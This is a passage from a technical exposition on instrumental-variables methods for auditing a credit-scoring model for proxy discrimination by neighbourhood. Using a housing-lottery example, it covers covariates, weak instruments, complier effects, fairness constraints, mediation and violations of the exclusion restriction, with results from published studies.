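The figure of $-20$ arises because the first regression omits the covariate. Winners are more likely to have children and so to start out in poorer neighbourhoods, so without the covariate the lottery appears to move people by $-0.5$ steps. The second regression includes the covariate and correctly estimates the effect of winning on credit scores at 10 points, and 10 divided by $-0.5$ is $-20$. More generally, the part of the proxy that the first regression leaves unexplained is certain to be uncorrelated only with the variables in that regression. *Chapter 4 Part 3*, a set of study notes on a textbook by Angrist and Pischke, cites a published example from 1972, in which Griliches and Mason controlled for age in the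 second stage but not the first.

Including the covariate in both regressions may not be enough if it enters in the wrong form. *When is TSLS Actually LATE?* (Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the covariates, as entered, must predict the instrument's average exactly at each of their values. Its example has three equally common types of people, whose chances of getting $Z = 1$ are 4/5, 2/5 and 4/5. Suppose these are the chances in the housing lottery for households of one, two and three people. The best straight line through them is flat, so adding household size as a single number adjusts for nothing. If two-person households also score 10 points higher for unrelated reasons, two-stage least squares gives $-6$ instead of $-10$.

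A separate indicator for each household size would solve this. With many covariates, however, this approach requires an indicator for every combination of their values, and few studies have enough data for that. Blandhol and colleagues surveyed 99 published economics papers and found only one that used such specifications throughout. They suggest using machine learning to model the covariates flexibly. When they did this for thirteen published studies, some estimates differed from the two-stage result by nearly as much as that result differed from the ordinary regression estimate.

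Another mistake is to run the two regressions by hand and report the standard error from the second. The coefficient is right, but, as the course page *Instrumental Variables and 2SLS* explains, the standard error is calculated as if $\hat P$ were the actual proxy. The second regression uses the differences between actual scores and $\hat\beta \hat P$, when the correct calculation uses their differences from $\hat\beta P$. In the running example, the second regression gives a standard error of 0.61 when the correct one is 0.45. With other data, it could be too small. Dedicated software makes the correction automatically.

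With more than one instrument, the first regression combines them into a single fitted value. If the effect is the same for everyone, the result is a weighted average of the estimates each instrument would give alone, with more weight on instruments that shift the proxy more strongly. Angrist's notes give an example about the effect of a third child on whether mothers work. Using twins at the second birth as the instrument gives an estimate of $-0.084$. Using first two children of the same sex, after which parents are more likely to try for another, gives $-0.138$. Using both instruments gives $-0.098$, with a weight of 0.74 on twins. Wright weighted his six estimates equally, which is reasonable but usually less precise.

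### When the relation is not a straight line

Each additional unit of neighbourhood disadvantage may not lower a credit score by the same amount. Suppose the harm per unit grows with disadvantage, so that the term $-10P$ in the equation for $X$ becomes $-P^2$. Losing the lottery still lowers the score by 10 points on average, and the ratio is again $-10$. This ratio is a correct average over the moves that the lottery causes, which is why Angrist and Krueger recommend linear two-stage least squares as a starting point. But the average is not enough to correct a predictor. If the lender uses $X + 10P$, a person moved from disadvantage 5 to disadvantage 8 loses 9 points of lending score, and a person moved from 5 to 3 loses 4. The right correction is $X + P^2$.

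To find that correction, the auditor has to estimate a whole curve. If $X = g(P) + V$ and the average of $V$ does not depend on the instrument, then, apart from a constant,

$$E[X \mid Z = z] = E[g(P) \mid Z = z] \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The auditor can estimate the left side and has to solve for $g$. A lottery with two outcomes supplies only two equations, which is enough for a straight line but not for a curve. An instrument with many values, such as a lottery with prizes in many neighbourhoods, supplies more. Even then, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution, because the right side averages $g$ over many neighbourhoods and quite different curves can have nearly the same averages. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large or erratic solutions. This makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

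Non-linearity in the first stage is less of a problem, because a linear first regression works even when it describes the proxy badly. If the proxy is a yes-or-no variable, such as living in a poor neighbourhood, Angrist and Krueger warn against fitting a logistic curve in the first regression and putting its fitted values straight into the second. The result is reliable only if the logistic model is exactly right. An analyst can still use the logistic fitted values as an instrument.

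### Imposing fairness on an estimated function

*Fairness constraint in Structural Econometrics and Application to fair estimation* (Centorrino, Florens and Loubes, 2022) also combines instruments with fairness, but for a different purpose. In its example, a university uses past results to predict how applicants will do in a test. Students from private schools have done better, and the university does not want this to decide admissions. Families also choose schools for unrecorded reasons, so an ordinary regression would give a wrong estimate of the school's contribution.

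Let $Y$ be the test result, $C$ an applicant's ordinary characteristics, and $A$ the attribute that should not matter, here the type of school. The university wants a scoring function $\varphi(C, A)$. With an instrument $Z$, it can look for the function that satisfies

$$E[Y \mid Z] = E[\varphi(C,A) \mid Z],$$

which is the same kind of equation as the one for $g$. The paper writes it as $r = K\varphi$, where $r$ is the left side and $K$ is the operation of averaging a function for each value of the instrument.

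A second operation, $F$, measures how unfair a function is. A function $\varphi$ is fair if $F\varphi = 0$, so the fair functions make up the null space of $F$. The paper requires $F$ to be linear, so that the unfairness of a sum of two functions is the sum of their unfairnesses. It considers two definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires the average score to be the same in both groups, and "irrelevance in prediction" requires that $\varphi$ does not depend on $A$. Suppose the score is linear, $bC + cA$, and members of the group have on average $\Pi$ more of $C$ than other people. The gap between the average scores is then $\Pi b + c$, so parity requires $\Pi b + c = 0$, while irrelevance requires $c = 0$.

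Two methods produce a fair function, and they generally give different answers. The first solves the equation and then projects the solution onto the null space, which means taking the nearest fair function. The second searches only among fair functions for the one that comes closest to solving the equation. Suppose the unrestricted solution is $3C - 6A$ and the university wants irrelevance. Projection, with distance measured between coefficients, deletes the second term and leaves $3C$. The second method estimates the coefficient on $C$ again with $A$ left out. If group members tend to have less of $C$, the new coefficient absorbs part of the penalty for membership and might be 3.6. This fits the past results better, but only by using $C$ partly as a stand-in for $A$.

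An institution may find full fairness too costly, so the paper also describes a compromise, which minimises

$$\lVert r - K\varphi\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 + \rho\lVert F\varphi\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the function fits, the second is the regularisation penalty, and the third penalises unfairness with a weight $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$ the result is the ordinary instrumental estimate. As $\rho$ grows, the result approaches the solution found by searching among fair functions, which need not be the projection. The paper calls the distance from the unrestricted solution the "price for fairness". It gives a formula for choosing $\rho$ that balances this distance against the remaining unfairness, but the formula includes a weight that the decision-maker has to choose.

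The paper tests these methods only on simulated data for 1,000 people, with a true function that is unfair by both definitions. When the aim was parity, searching among fair functions gave the two groups very similar distributions of predictions. Projection equalised the averages by penalising members of one group who had low values of $C$, but left the distributions quite different. For irrelevance, projection seemed to work better, though Centorrino and colleagues suspect this was because the two groups already had similar characteristics.

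Here the instrument helps to estimate how applicants' characteristics affect the outcome that the institution wants to predict, after someone has chosen a definition of fairness. It does not measure a proxy effect, and a score can meet either definition and still exhibit proxy discrimination. In the running example, $R = X$ satisfies irrelevance because it does not use group membership, but it falls by 10 points with each step of disadvantage. $R = X + 20P$ satisfies parity because it gives both groups the same average score, but it rises by 10 points with each step.

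The condition for avoiding proxy discrimination, $\lambda_P + \beta\lambda_X = 0$, is a linear constraint like the others, so it fits the paper's framework. But it contains $\beta$, which the auditor has to estimate first, whereas the parity constraint contains $\Pi$, which anyone with records of the two groups can calculate.

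## What exactly does the estimate measure, and for whom?

The housing lottery gave an effect of −10 points per step of neighbourhood disadvantage. This total effect includes every consequence of living there. If living in a poorer neighbourhood lowers people's earnings, and lower earnings reduce their credit scores, that loss is part of the −10. The definition of proxy discrimination requires the total effect, because the intervention $do(P = p)$ also changes everything the neighbourhood affects.

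Some auditors will want to estimate only part of the total effect. Those who take the sceptical viewpoint may accept low income as a legitimate reason for a lower score, even if the neighbourhood has reduced that income. Only the part of the effect that does not pass through income, called the direct effect with respect to income, would then need correcting. One lottery is not enough to estimate it.

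### Separating out a direct effect

Suppose each step of disadvantage lowers annual income $M$, in thousands of dollars, by 2, and each thousand dollars adds 3 points to the credit score:

$$M = -2P + V_M, \qquad X = -4P + 3M + V_X.$$

Of the 10 points lost per step, 6 go through income and 4 do not. The obvious way to isolate the 4 is to add income to both regressions as a covariate. But income is a consequence of the neighbourhood, and unrecorded causes such as health affect both income and credit score. Winners of the lottery live one step lower on the index, earn 2 more and score 10 points higher. If $a$ is the estimated direct effect and $b$ the estimated effect of income, the lottery requires only that

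$$a - 2b = -10.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The correct $b = 3$ gives $a = -4$. But if healthy people both earn more and pay their bills more reliably, the regression might estimate $b$ as 5. That gives $a = 0$, and the auditor reports that neighbourhoods have no direct effect.

A second instrument, one that shifts income, supplies the missing equation. Suppose chance windfalls raise some people's income by 5 without affecting where they live, and these people score 15 points higher. Then $b = 3$ and $a = -4$. The windfall has to meet the same three conditions as the lottery, so it must affect the credit score only through income. That is doubtful if people use windfalls to pay off debts, because doing so could raise a score more than the same amount of salary would.

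The calculation also assumes that a thousand dollars is worth the same number of points in every neighbourhood. Frölich and Huber (2014), in *Direct and Indirect Treatment Effects*, drop this assumption. Their design is for a yes-or-no treatment, so let $P$ be 1 for people in a poor neighbourhood and 0 for everyone else. Write $M(p)$ for the income a person would have in neighbourhood $p$, and $X(p, m)$ for their score in neighbourhood $p$ with income $m$. The total effect splits into two parts:

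$$E[X(1,M(1)) - X(0,M(0))] = \underbrace{E[X(1,M(0)) - X(0,M(0))]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{E[X(1,M(1)) - X(1,M(0))]}_{\text{through income}}.$$

The difficult quantity to estimate is $X(1, M(0))$, the score a person would get if they lived in a poor neighbourhood but had the income they would have had elsewhere. The design takes four steps to estimate its average among people whose neighbourhood depends on the lottery.

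1. Rank people by income among those with the same kind of neighbourhood and the same windfall. A person's rank stands for health, skill and every other unrecorded cause of income.
2. Compare only people of equal rank. Their incomes differ because of neighbourhoods and windfalls, which in this comparison have nothing to do with the other causes of credit scores.
3. Give more weight to people in poor neighbourhoods whose windfalls make up for the income they lost by living there, until this group has the same distribution of incomes as people of equal rank in better neighbourhoods.
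4. Take the average score of the reweighted group. Subtracting the average of $X(0, M(0))$ gives the direct effect, and the rest of the total goes through income.

Step 1 requires that a single ranking captures everything unrecorded about income. Step 3 requires that windfalls vary enough to offset the neighbourhood's effect. The lottery must also affect income only by moving people.

Frölich and Huber tried the method on 2,886 people from a British household survey, to test whether education improves people's ability to take part in social life directly or by raising their incomes. They used a rise in the school-leaving age as the instrument for education, and windfalls such as lottery wins and redundancy payments as the instrument for income. On a scale from 0 to 9, the total effect was 3.1 with a standard error of 1.7. The flexible method put the direct effect at 3.7 or 4.1, depending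 on which incomes it held fixed, with standard errors of 16.8 and 35.5. A linear version put the direct effect at 3.1 with a standard error of 1.8. The linear estimate is much more precise, but it can be used only if the effect of income does not depend on education, and the flexible estimates are too imprecise to check that. An auditor with a few thousand records would probably face the same choice.

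### The people whom the instrument moves

In the running example, we have assumed that neighbourhoods affect everyone's score equally. If they don't, a lottery provides no information about the effect on people who would live in the same place whether they won or lost.

Compliers are people whose proxy value changes when the instrument changes. With a yes-or-no proxy, they leave a poor neighbourhood if they win and stay if they lose. Some people would stay even if they won, and others would leave even if they lost. In principle there could also be defiers, who would live in a poor neighbourhood only if they won.

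Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what the instrumental estimate means in such a population. Let $\tau$ be the effect of a poor neighbourhood on a given person's score. Because the draw is random and affects scores only through the neighbourhood, the gap between winners and losers comes entirely from people who move. Dividing it by the gap in where they live gives

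$$\frac{\Pr(\text{complier})\,E[\tau \mid \text{complier}] - \Pr(\text{defier})\,E[\tau \mid \text{defier}]}{\Pr(\text{complier}) - \Pr(\text{defier})}.$$

The effect on defiers enters the numerator with a minus sign because winning moves them in the opposite direction from compliers. If half the population are compliers who lose 6 points from living in a poor neighbourhood, and a fifth are defiers who lose 15, the numerator is $-3 + 3 = 0$. The estimate is therefore zero, even though poor neighbourhoods harm everybody who moves.

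Imbens and Angrist exclude such cases by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the instrument moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Without defiers, the expression reduces to $E[\tau \mid \text{complier}]$, the local average treatment effect. Monotonicity is plausible for a housing lottery, since few people would move somewhere poorer because they had won. It is less plausible when the instrument is which official decides a case. In the Vietnam draft example, the estimated loss of 2,741 dollars a year is the average for men who served because of their lottery number, and does not cover men who would have volunteered anyway.

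When a proxy takes many values, the estimate also gives more weight to people whom the instrument moves further. If winning changes person $i$'s place on the index by $\pi_i$, and each step on the index changes their score by $\beta_i$, the ratio is $E[\pi_i\beta_i]/E[\pi_i]$.

### When an audit has to speak for everyone

Suppose members of the racial group make up half the population. Among them, 30 per cent are compliers, perhaps because many landlords turn them away even with a prize in hand, and living in a poor neighbourhood lowers a member's score by 6 points. Among everyone else, 60 per cent are compliers and the effect is −12. Winners then score higher than losers by

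$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 12 = 4.5 \text{ points},$$

and are less likely to live in a poor neighbourhood by $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.45$. The estimate is $4.5/(-0.45) = -10$, while the population average is −9. The two differ because group members are half the population but only a third of the compliers.

The errors for each group are larger than the one-point gap. A lender who adds 10 points for everyone in a poor neighbourhood gives members 4 points too many and everyone else 2 too few. Adding 9 points would keep the average score the same if everyone moved, but the distribution of scores would still change, so the predictor would still exhibit proxy discrimination. An auditor with records of race could compute the two ratios separately and find −6 and −12. But lenders often lack those records, and using a different correction for each group would mean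 scoring applicants by race.

The figure of −9 also assumes that the other 70 per cent of members would respond like the compliers, which the lottery can't establish. If the effect on them were −2, the average for members would be −3.2. If it were −15, the average would be −12.3. The lottery results would be the same in both cases. For an audit that has to cover the whole group, this assumption seems to merit more attention than the difference between −9 and −10.

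An auditor can't tell from the records which individuals are compliers, since a lottery winner in a good neighbourhood might have moved there anyway. But the auditor can learn which groups compliers come from by comparing the first stage across recorded groups. A second instrument may have different compliers, which could explain why, in Angrist's notes, twins and same-sex siblings gave different estimates of how a third child affects mothers' work. An estimate for compliers is most useful when the decision concerns people like them, such as whether to extend the lottery, but the definition of proxy discrimination concerns every applicant.

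### How covariates change the average

If covariates enter in the wrong form, two-stage least squares may not give an average effect over compliers. Blandhol and colleagues prove that the estimate then generally also depends on people whose treatment the instrument does not change, and that it gives some of them negative weight.

In their example with winning chances of 4/5, 2/5 and 4/5, and with the mix of people they assume, the estimate equals 9/7 of the average effect on compliers minus 2/7 of the average effect on those who would get the treatment anyway. Suppose the treatment is living in a better neighbourhood, which raises compliers' scores by 6 points and the other group's by 30. The estimate is then about $-0.9$ points, so a better neighbourhood appears to do slight harm although it helps both groups.

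A simple check is the RESET test. The analyst regresses the instrument on the covariates and tests whether powers of the fitted values, such as squares and cubes, improve the prediction. If they do, the covariates enter in the wrong form. None of the 99 economics papers in the survey by Blandhol and colleagues reported this test, though 30 of them described their results in terms of compliers or local average effects. Failing the test need not change the estimate much. Card's well-known study of how schooling affects wages fails it decisively, but a more flexible estimate is only about 8 per cent smaller.

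Even correctly entered covariates change the weights. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) shows that when the instrument is a lottery, the usual regression gives extra weight to groups in which the odds of winning are close to even. Its example is an Oregon lottery that let low-income adults apply for public health insurance. In the full sample of 23,441 people, the weighting made no difference, and each method gave an estimate of about one more outpatient visit in six months due to insurance. Among 58 people in three-person households, the average effect for compliers was 4.0 visits, but the usual regression gave 2.8. A sample that small can only illustrate the problem. An auditor can avoid the problem by estimating the complier average directly, as the paper advises. This means computing the instrument's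 effects on the feature and on the proxy in each covariate group, averaging each effect over the whole population, and dividing one average by the other.

The instrument can also move people in different directions in different groups. Słoczyński (2020) shows that if some covariate groups contain only compliers and others only defiers, the usual regression gives some groups negative weight. Letting the lottery have a separate effect in each group solves this, but it turns one instrument into many, most of them weak. In *Inference on LATEs with covariates*, Boot and Nibbering (2024) find that two-stage least squares is severely biased in that situation and derive confidence intervals that remain valid.

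### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if its effect on the proxy is small compared with the uncertainty about that effect. Lottery winners and losers always differ slightly, by chance, in group membership and wealth. If the lottery hardly changes where people live, these chance differences account for much of the gap in where winners and losers live, and the same differences also affect credit scores. The estimate then moves towards the biased slope of the ordinary regression. It also becomes erratic because the denominator of the ratio may be close to zero, and the usual standard error no longer measures its uncertainty accurately.

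The standard measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, F is the square of the ratio of the first-stage estimate to its standard error. In the running example, with 10,000 people and a lottery that moves winners a full step, F is about 1,430. If winning moved them a tenth of a step, F would be about 12.5.

For two decades the rule of thumb was that F should exceed 10. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this threshold came from simulations with independent errors. It was meant to keep the bias below a tenth of the ordinary regression's, and the actual error rate of a nominal 5 per cent test at or below 15 per cent. When observations come in clusters, such as tenants of the same building, the ordinary F overstates the instrument's strength, and analysts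 should use the effective F, a corrected version.

More recent advice is divided. In 2022 the economist David Lee and coauthors showed that, with one instrument, the usual 5 per cent test is guaranteed to have a 5 per cent error rate only if F is at least 104.7. They proposed the tF procedure, which widens the confidence interval by an amount that depends on F. Angrist and Michal Kolesár replied in 2023 that conventional methods are reliable with one instrument and independent errors, and that the serious problems arise with many instruments.

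An auditor can avoid the dispute by using the Anderson–Rubin method, which is valid however weak the instrument is. For each candidate value $b$ of the proxy effect, the method subtracts $bP$ from each person's credit score $X$. If $b$ is the true effect, this removes the lottery's entire effect on the score, so the average of $X - bP$ should differ between winners and losers only by chance. The 95 per cent interval consists of every $b$ for which a test at the 5 per cent level finds no significant difference.

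For the lottery that moves winners a tenth of a step, if the sample averages happen to equal the true ones, the estimate is −10 with a standard error of 4.5. The conventional interval runs from −18.8 to −1.2, and the Anderson–Rubin interval runs from −18.3 to 3.6. An auditor using the conventional interval would report that neighbourhoods lower credit scores. The Anderson–Rubin interval includes zero, so an auditor using it could not rule out that they have no effect, even though F is above 10. If F fell below about 3.8, the Anderson–Rubin interval would extend to infinity, because the auditor could not rule out from the data that the lottery moves nobody.

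### What happened when researchers recomputed published estimates

Lal and colleagues searched three leading political science journals from 2010 to 2022 for every article that relied on an instrument for a single variable. They found 114 and could reproduce a main result in 67, which contained 70 designs.

| Finding | Designs |
|---|---|
| No first-stage F reported | 12 of 70 |
| Effective F below 10 | 8 of 70 |
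| Not significant at 5%, as published | 7 of 70 |
| Not significant at 5%, Anderson–Rubin | 12 of 70 |
| Not significant at 5%, tF procedure | 19 of 54 with one instrument |
| Instrumental estimate larger than the ordinary one | 68 of 70 |
| At least five times larger | 24 of 70 |

The median effective F was 53.5, well above 10 but only half the threshold from Lee's result. Lal and colleagues recommend reporting the effective F and not discarding a design just because its F is below 10. For those designs, they recommend using the Anderson–Rubin or tF method. Only two of the articles used an Anderson–Rubin test.

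The last two rows of the table are more worrying than the rest. Researchers usually turn to instruments because they suspect that the ordinary estimate is too large, yet the instrumental estimate was nearly always larger, with a median ratio of 3.4. Among the 58 observational designs, it exceeded the ordinary estimate by more when the first stage was weaker. The experimental designs did not clearly show this pattern, though there were only 12.

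Lal and colleagues' main explanation for this gap is that many of the instruments were invalid, because they affected the outcome by another route or shared causes with it, and that dividing by a weak first stage magnified the error. Selective publication probably contributes too, because the standard error of the instrumental estimate was typically 3.8 times that of the ordinary one, so only large estimates reached statistical significance. Differences between compliers and other people could in principle produce such a gap, but Lal and colleagues calculate that effects would have to vary implausibly widely.

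An auditor can use this pattern as a warning. In the running example, the ordinary slope of −16 already exaggerates the harm neighbourhoods cause. If an instrument gave an estimate of −50, a flaw in the instrument would be a more likely explanation than unusually sensitive compliers.

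## What does the exclusion restriction demand, and what does a violation cost?

A small violation of the exclusion restriction can produce a large error in the estimate. Suppose the true effect of neighbourhood disadvantage on credit scores is −10 points per step on the disadvantage index. Suppose also that winning the housing lottery moves people only a tenth of a step down the index, which raises their scores by 1 point, and adds another 4 points by some other route. Winners then score 5 points higher than losers, and dividing 5 by −0.1 gives an estimate of −50 points per step, five times the true effect.

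The exclusion restriction assumes that the instrument affects the outcome only through the proxy. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, calls this the most critical assumption behind the method and typically the most controversial.

### Formal statements

In a causal graph, the exclusion restriction means that no arrow runs directly from the lottery result $Z$ to the credit score $X$, and every chain of arrows from $Z$ to $X$ passes through the neighbourhood $P$. Better neighbourhoods may lead to better-paid jobs, which raise credit scores, but the restriction still holds because this effect passes through $P$. It fails if the prize flats are also cheaper, because the savings can raise scores independently of the neighbourhood.

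In the equation $X = \beta P + \delta Z + V$, the restriction is $\delta = 0$. Textbooks tend to omit the term $\delta Z$, which leaves the assumption implicit, as Imbens observes, and therefore easy to miss.

A more explicit version uses potential outcomes, meaning the values a variable would take for one person under different circumstances. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, applied this framework to instruments. Let $X_i(p, z)$ be the score person $i$ would have if they lived at disadvantage $p$ and their lottery result were $z$. The restriction is then

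$$X_i(p, 1) = X_i(p, 0) = X_i(p) \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and every } p.$$

Checking the exclusion restriction requires imagining the same person living in the same place, once as a winner and once as a loser, and asking whether their credit score would differ.

This is more than the ratio requires. If winning, by routes other than neighbourhood, raised the scores of a random half of the winners by 3 points and lowered the other half's by 3, $\delta$ would average zero and the estimate would still be −10. Imbens lists weaker versions like this. But it is hard to see why unrelated side effects would cancel, so anyone defending the weak version usually ends up defending the strong one.

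### What a fair draw does not guarantee

A fair draw makes winners and losers alike before the result but does not affect what winners receive afterwards. For this reason, Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, state independence and exclusion as separate assumptions and point out that randomisation has no bearing on exclusion.

Imbens describes an experiment in which randomly chosen doctors got a letter about flu vaccination. Among 2,861 patients, the letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points and lowered the rate of hospital admission by 1.5 points. The ratio of these two effects implies that the vaccine cut a patient's risk of admission by about 12.5 points, with a standard error of 9. About 19 per cent of patients would have had the vaccine without the letter, and they were probably the ones at higher risk. If the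 letter also prompted doctors to tell these patients to avoid crowds, and this lowered their risk by 4 points, the advice alone would account for half of the 1.5-point fall in admissions.

The Vietnam draft lottery has a similar problem, but with a different group of people. Drawing a draft-eligible number probably didn't reduce the earnings of a man who would have volunteered anyway, or of a man with a disqualifying illness. But a fit man who did not want to serve had a reason to stay in education or leave the country, and either could change what he earned later. If avoiding the draft accounted for 100 dollars of the 436-dollar earnings gap between eligible and ineligible men, it would account for about 630 dollars of the estimated 2,741-dollar loss from military service. If the extra education raised earnings instead, service reduced earnings by more than the estimate suggests.

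In both examples, the problem comes from people whose treatment the instrument did not change. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses simple cases to show that exclusion is likely to fail among such people in some common designs. They affect the estimate, even though it is supposed to be about compliers, because any effect of the instrument on their outcomes still enters the numerator.

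### The size of the error

If independence holds but exclusion fails, the term $\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ no longer drops out of the covariance of the instrument and the feature. Dividing by $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,P)$, which equals $\pi\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, then gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,P)} = \beta + \frac{\delta}{\pi}.$$

The error is the direct effect of the instrument divided by the first stage.

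Suppose the prize in the running example is a voucher that also pays part of the rent, and that this raises a winner's score by 3 points wherever they live. Winners now score 13 points higher than losers and live one step lower on the index, so the estimate is −13. If winning moved people by only a quarter of a step, the neighbourhood would add 2.5 points and the help with rent would still add 3. The estimate would then be 5.5 divided by −0.25, which is −22. The same 3-point violation would produce an error of 12 points instead of 3.

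A lender who acted on the second estimate would use $X + 22P$, and the lending score would rise by 12 points with every step of disadvantage. If the lender had deleted the neighbourhood instead, the score would have fallen by 10 points per step. By the definition of proxy discrimination, acting on the audit would therefore be slightly worse than deleting the neighbourhood.

The error can also go the other way. If winners ran up debts furnishing their new flats, and this lowered their scores by 3 points, the two estimates would be −7 and +2. An auditor using the second lottery would then conclude that poor neighbourhoods improve people's credit.

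Failures of independence bias the estimate in the same way. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) derives a formula that adds the two kinds of violation and scales up the sum by a factor that is larger for weaker instruments. In the notation used here, the error becomes $(\delta + \eta)/\pi$, where $\eta$ is the difference between winners and losers in all other causes of the credit score.

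More data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 100 people, the 95 per cent interval around −13 runs from roughly −21 to −5 and includes the truth. With 10,000 it runs from −13.8 to −12.2, and with a million from −13.1 to −12.9. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) describes an estimator in this situation as "confidently wrong". A high first-stage F doesn't prevent this either. With 10,000 people, the lottery that moves winners a quarter of a step has an F of about 79, far above the old threshold of 10. F compares the first stage with sampling error and doesn't measure whether the prize affects the outcome in other ways.

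When the proxy is a yes-or-no variable, the first stage is the share of compliers, so having few compliers also magnifies the bias. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) simulates a population in which only 15 per cent are compliers and the instrument has a direct effect of 0.20 on everyone else. The estimate attributes all of that effect to the compliers, adding 0.20 × 85/15, or about 1.1, for each of them. The bias shrinks if a recorded covariate predicts who the compliers are, because the analyst can then give more weight to groups that contain many. In the housing lottery, suppose a fifth of the applicants are families with children, who move a full step when they win, and everyone else moves a quarter of a step. The estimate for all applicants is −17.5. An auditor who looked only at families would get −13, but that estimate would not cover the other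 applicants.

### When a flawed instrument is worse than none

The alternative to a doubtful instrument is often the ordinary regression, which has a bias of its own. In the running example, with family wealth as a hidden confounder, that bias is about −6. The table shows both estimates when winning also raises scores by 3 points directly. (Other influences on where people live adjust so that the overall spread stays the same. The true effect is −10 throughout.)

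| Winning moves people by | Instrumental estimate | Ordinary regression | Ordinary regression, lottery result as a covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −13.0 | −16.4 | −16.9 |
| 0.5 steps | −16.0 | −16.2 | −16.2 |
| 0.25 steps | −22.0 | −16.1 | −16.0 |
| 0.1 steps | −40.0 | −16.0 | −16.0 |

In large samples, the instrument does better than the ordinary regression only if

$$|\delta| < |\pi| \times |\text{bias of the ordinary regression}|.$$

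Here the break-even point is just under half a step. *Choosing the Right Approach at the Right Time* (2023) finds the same pattern analytically. A strong instrument can tolerate a moderate violation, but a weak one performs poorly whatever the violation. Angrist and Krueger call a bad instrument the most important potential problem with the method, partly because it can produce much more bias than ordinary regression.

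The last column shows the slope when the auditor adds the lottery to the ordinary regression as a covariate instead of using it as an instrument. This removes the 3-point direct effect, but it also removes the only unconfounded variation in neighbourhood, so the remaining variation is more confounded than before. The ordinary slope is a weighted average of the instrumental estimate and the last-column slope (with weights of 1/8 and 7/8 in the first row), so it always lies between them. When those two estimates err in the same direction, as here, the last-column slope is the most accurate of the three only if the instrumental estimate is the least accurate, and even then it barely improves on the ordinary slope.

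An auditor can't apply the inequality directly, because it contains two unknowns, $\delta$ and the bias of the ordinary regression. Anyone who knew that bias could subtract it and would not need an instrument. But the inequality does show that a larger effect of the lottery on the proxy leaves room for a larger violation of exclusion, and that exclusion must hold almost exactly if the lottery barely changes the proxy.

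### Closing one route leaves the rest

An auditor who knows about the rent could collect rent records and include them as a covariate. Even if this works, it deals with only one route. The voucher might come with a financial adviser, or the new landlords might report rent payments to credit bureaus. Losers who were determined to move might borrow to do so anyway. The restriction requires all such effects to be zero, including those nobody has thought of.

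Controlling for a variable can also bias the estimate from a valid instrument. Suppose the voucher adds 2,000 dollars to winners' savings, but savings have no effect on credit scores, so the exclusion restriction holds and the estimate is −10. Thriftier people save more and also have higher scores, by 1.5 points for every extra 1,000 dollars they save because of their thrift. An auditor who holds savings constant compares winners with losers who saved the same amount without a voucher. Because those losers are thriftier, their scores are 3 points higher than they would otherwise be, so the gap between winners and losers shrinks from 10 points to 7 and the estimate becomes −7.

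Gallen and Raymond (2021) explain in *Broken Instruments* that omitting the rival variable biases the estimate if that variable affects the outcome, but controlling for it biases the estimate if it only shares a hidden cause with the outcome. The analyst therefore has to know which causal graph is right before deciding whether to control for the variable, even though the control was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

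### Rain, and everything it affects

Weather has been a favourite instrument since Wright's work on flaxseed, because nobody controls it. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon counted the ways it could violate exclusion by searching the social science literature for studies that linked weather to other variables, whether they used it as an instrument or studied it directly. An early draft, whose abstract Gelman (2020) quotes in *Piranhas in the rain*, covered 185 studies and found 137 variables. *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, the version published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2025, reports 194 variables.

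Each of these is a potential violation for every study that uses weather as an instrument for something else. If rain lowers election turnout, a researcher might use it to estimate how turnout affects the result. But economists have also used weather as an instrument for farm output, energy prices, pollution, migration and even managers' moods, and several of these could plausibly affect how people vote. Mellon's sensitivity analyses showed that direct effects of plausible size would often be enough to overturn published results.

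Mellon recommends routinely searching for everything an instrument is known to affect and asking whether each item could affect the outcome, a method that works for any instrument. *It may be time to reconsider weather variables as instruments* (2022), an economist's blog post about the paper, quotes its use of Cunningham's remark that a good instrument should have a "certain ridiculousness", meaning that its connection with the outcome should seem absurd until someone explains the mechanism. Mellon objects that links between weather and social life no longer seem absurd enough to meet this standard.

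Gallen and Raymond reach a similar conclusion from about 960 economics papers published between 1995 and 2019. They identify six overused groups of instruments, which appear in 317 of the papers: weather, terrain and bodies of water, the number and sex of siblings, ethnic diversity, religion, and past immigration. They quote Morck and Yeung's observation that "each successful use of an instrument creates an additional latent variable problem" for every other use of that instrument. A new paper should change how likely a researcher thinks a violation is, even though publishing it doesn't cause one.

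A long list does not by itself invalidate an instrument, though, because a variable on it matters only if it has a large enough effect on the outcome in question. Gaurav Sood, whose comments appear in Gelman's post, thinks that studies of brief local changes in weather are less suspect than studies of droughts or climate. Mellon answers that the weather on polling day is correlated with the weather of the preceding weeks, and that the usual controls for long-run averages do not remove this correlation. Gelman broadly agrees with Mellon but doubts that so many large effects can exist side by side, since they would constantly interfere with one another. If he is right, some of the 194 links are false positives. Researchers who use weather as an instrument would then have fewer possible violations to worry about, but more reason to doubt their own first stages, which come from the same literature.

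Newer work tends to assume that the instrument also affects the outcome by other routes. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) re-examines a study that used good weather as an instrument for a film's opening-weekend audience. Someone who skips the cinema on a sunny Saturday may go the week after, which affects later audiences directly. Studios may also time their releases by the weather. The paper therefore calculates how much the result depends on these possibilities.

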